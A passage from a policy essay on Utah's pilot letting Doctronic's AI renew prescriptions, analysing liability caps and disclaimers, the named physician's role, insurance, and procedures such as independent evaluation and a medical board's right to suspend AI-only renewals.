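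Such a cap could affect where a company sets its risk threshold. In the earlier example, where a $15 review caught 80% of errors and an average error cost $5,000, the threshold was 0.375%. If the company would never pay more than $200, a threshold based only on its own costs would be

15 ÷ (0.8 × 200) = 9.4%

which is 25 times as high. A real company would also worry about its reputation and about losing the state's permission, so it wouldn't go that far. But the cap would still push it towards too few reviews.

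To protect patients, the contract preserves every legal remedy they already have. This doesn't solve the problem, because the disclaimers were in a separate agreement between Doctronic and its users. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warned that the company could use the disclaimers in court to limit its duty of care. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, so it proposed removing all three terms, at least for renewals.

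The state later listed updated terms that clarify liability as one of its improvements to the pilot. According to the FAQ, the state's agreements also forbid companies from "broadly" disclaiming liability for medical harm, and companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. This is progress, but it is unclear from the FAQ whether Doctronic adopted all three changes, and "broadly" could allow narrower disclaimers.

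Insurers could also set limits. If an insurer decided that unsupervised renewals of apixaban were too risky to cover, Doctronic might have to send them to a doctor even if its agreement allowed the AI to handle them alone. An insurer has money at stake, so it has a good reason to examine the company's error rates. A company that insures itself avoids that outside check.

Every renewal carries the name of one of the company's licensed physicians, even if that physician never saw the case. The FAQ presents this as accountability and states that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". However, in the contract the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the system, acts only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient.

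That protection is fair to the doctor, because she couldn't have prevented a mistake she had no chance to see. But it also means her name adds little to patients' safety. The contract preserves legal remedies, so a patient could still sue her, but a court might find it hard to decide what she did wrong. It would be more honest to name the company as responsible for the decision and the doctor as responsible only for the cases she reviewed.

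Responsibility can be divided further. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood thinner, but the dispensing record doesn't show it. A new version of the AI model drops the question that would have revealed the change, the system renews the drug, and the pharmacist dispenses it. Yang and colleagues warn that such harm can occur with no one clearly responsible. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility before doctors review fewer renewals.

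A simple default would be to make Doctronic pay the patient first, then let it recover money from anyone else at fault. The company chose the model, the data sources and most of the thresholds, so it is in the best position to correct them. The contract already gives the state similar protection by requiring Doctronic to cover claims against the Office and the licensing division that arise from the company's work.

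### Procedures for settling these disputes

Better procedures could prevent some disputes among doctors, officials and companies about acceptable risk and make the others easier to resolve, but they won't make these groups agree.

Prior consultation is the least demanding option. If the state had shown the formulary to the medical and pharmacy boards in October 2025, their members might have raised concerns about flecainide before the launch instead of months afterwards. The new working group makes this more likely in future, although 40 proposals are a lot for part of a 14-member board to read carefully. The group could concentrate on proposals that involve dangerous drugs or first prescriptions. But consultation gives the board only a chance to be heard, so an agency that has already made up its mind can go ahead anyway.

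Published reasons make that harder. The Office's May memo gave reasons for its position on health records, so critics can point to specific weaknesses in them. The contract gives no comparable reasons for how many cases doctors review in each phase. For each number, the state should publish who proposed it, what evidence supports it, how much harm it would allow, and what result would change it. If the state and the board still disagreed, the public could see whether the dispute was about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

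An independent evaluation can settle many of the factual questions. The board fears the system will miss changes in patients' health, and Doctronic believes it won't. An outside team can test this with invented patients. For new proposals, the Office will approve the outside evaluators. Letting the medical board choose one of them would make the results more credible to doctors. The evaluation also needs to come early, because one that arrives after thousands of renewals can't protect the patients who received them.

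The board could also have a limited right to suspend an activity. It might return a drug or a whole phase to advance review by doctors for 30 days while the Office investigates and publishes a reply. Patients could still get their medicine during the suspension. The board would need new evidence to suspend the same activity again, so that it couldn't block a pilot indefinitely.

Utah already accepts the principle for some pilots. In those that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla's, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns the system to full physician review. But this happens only after someone has been harmed, whereas a board of clinicians could act on a warning, as its members did with flecainide.

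This right would have changed nothing in April 2026, because doctors were already approving every renewal. It would matter when the Office decides to let Doctronic's system send prescriptions by itself. The state should have to publish its evidence and wait for the board's answer before any group of drugs moves to the second phase.
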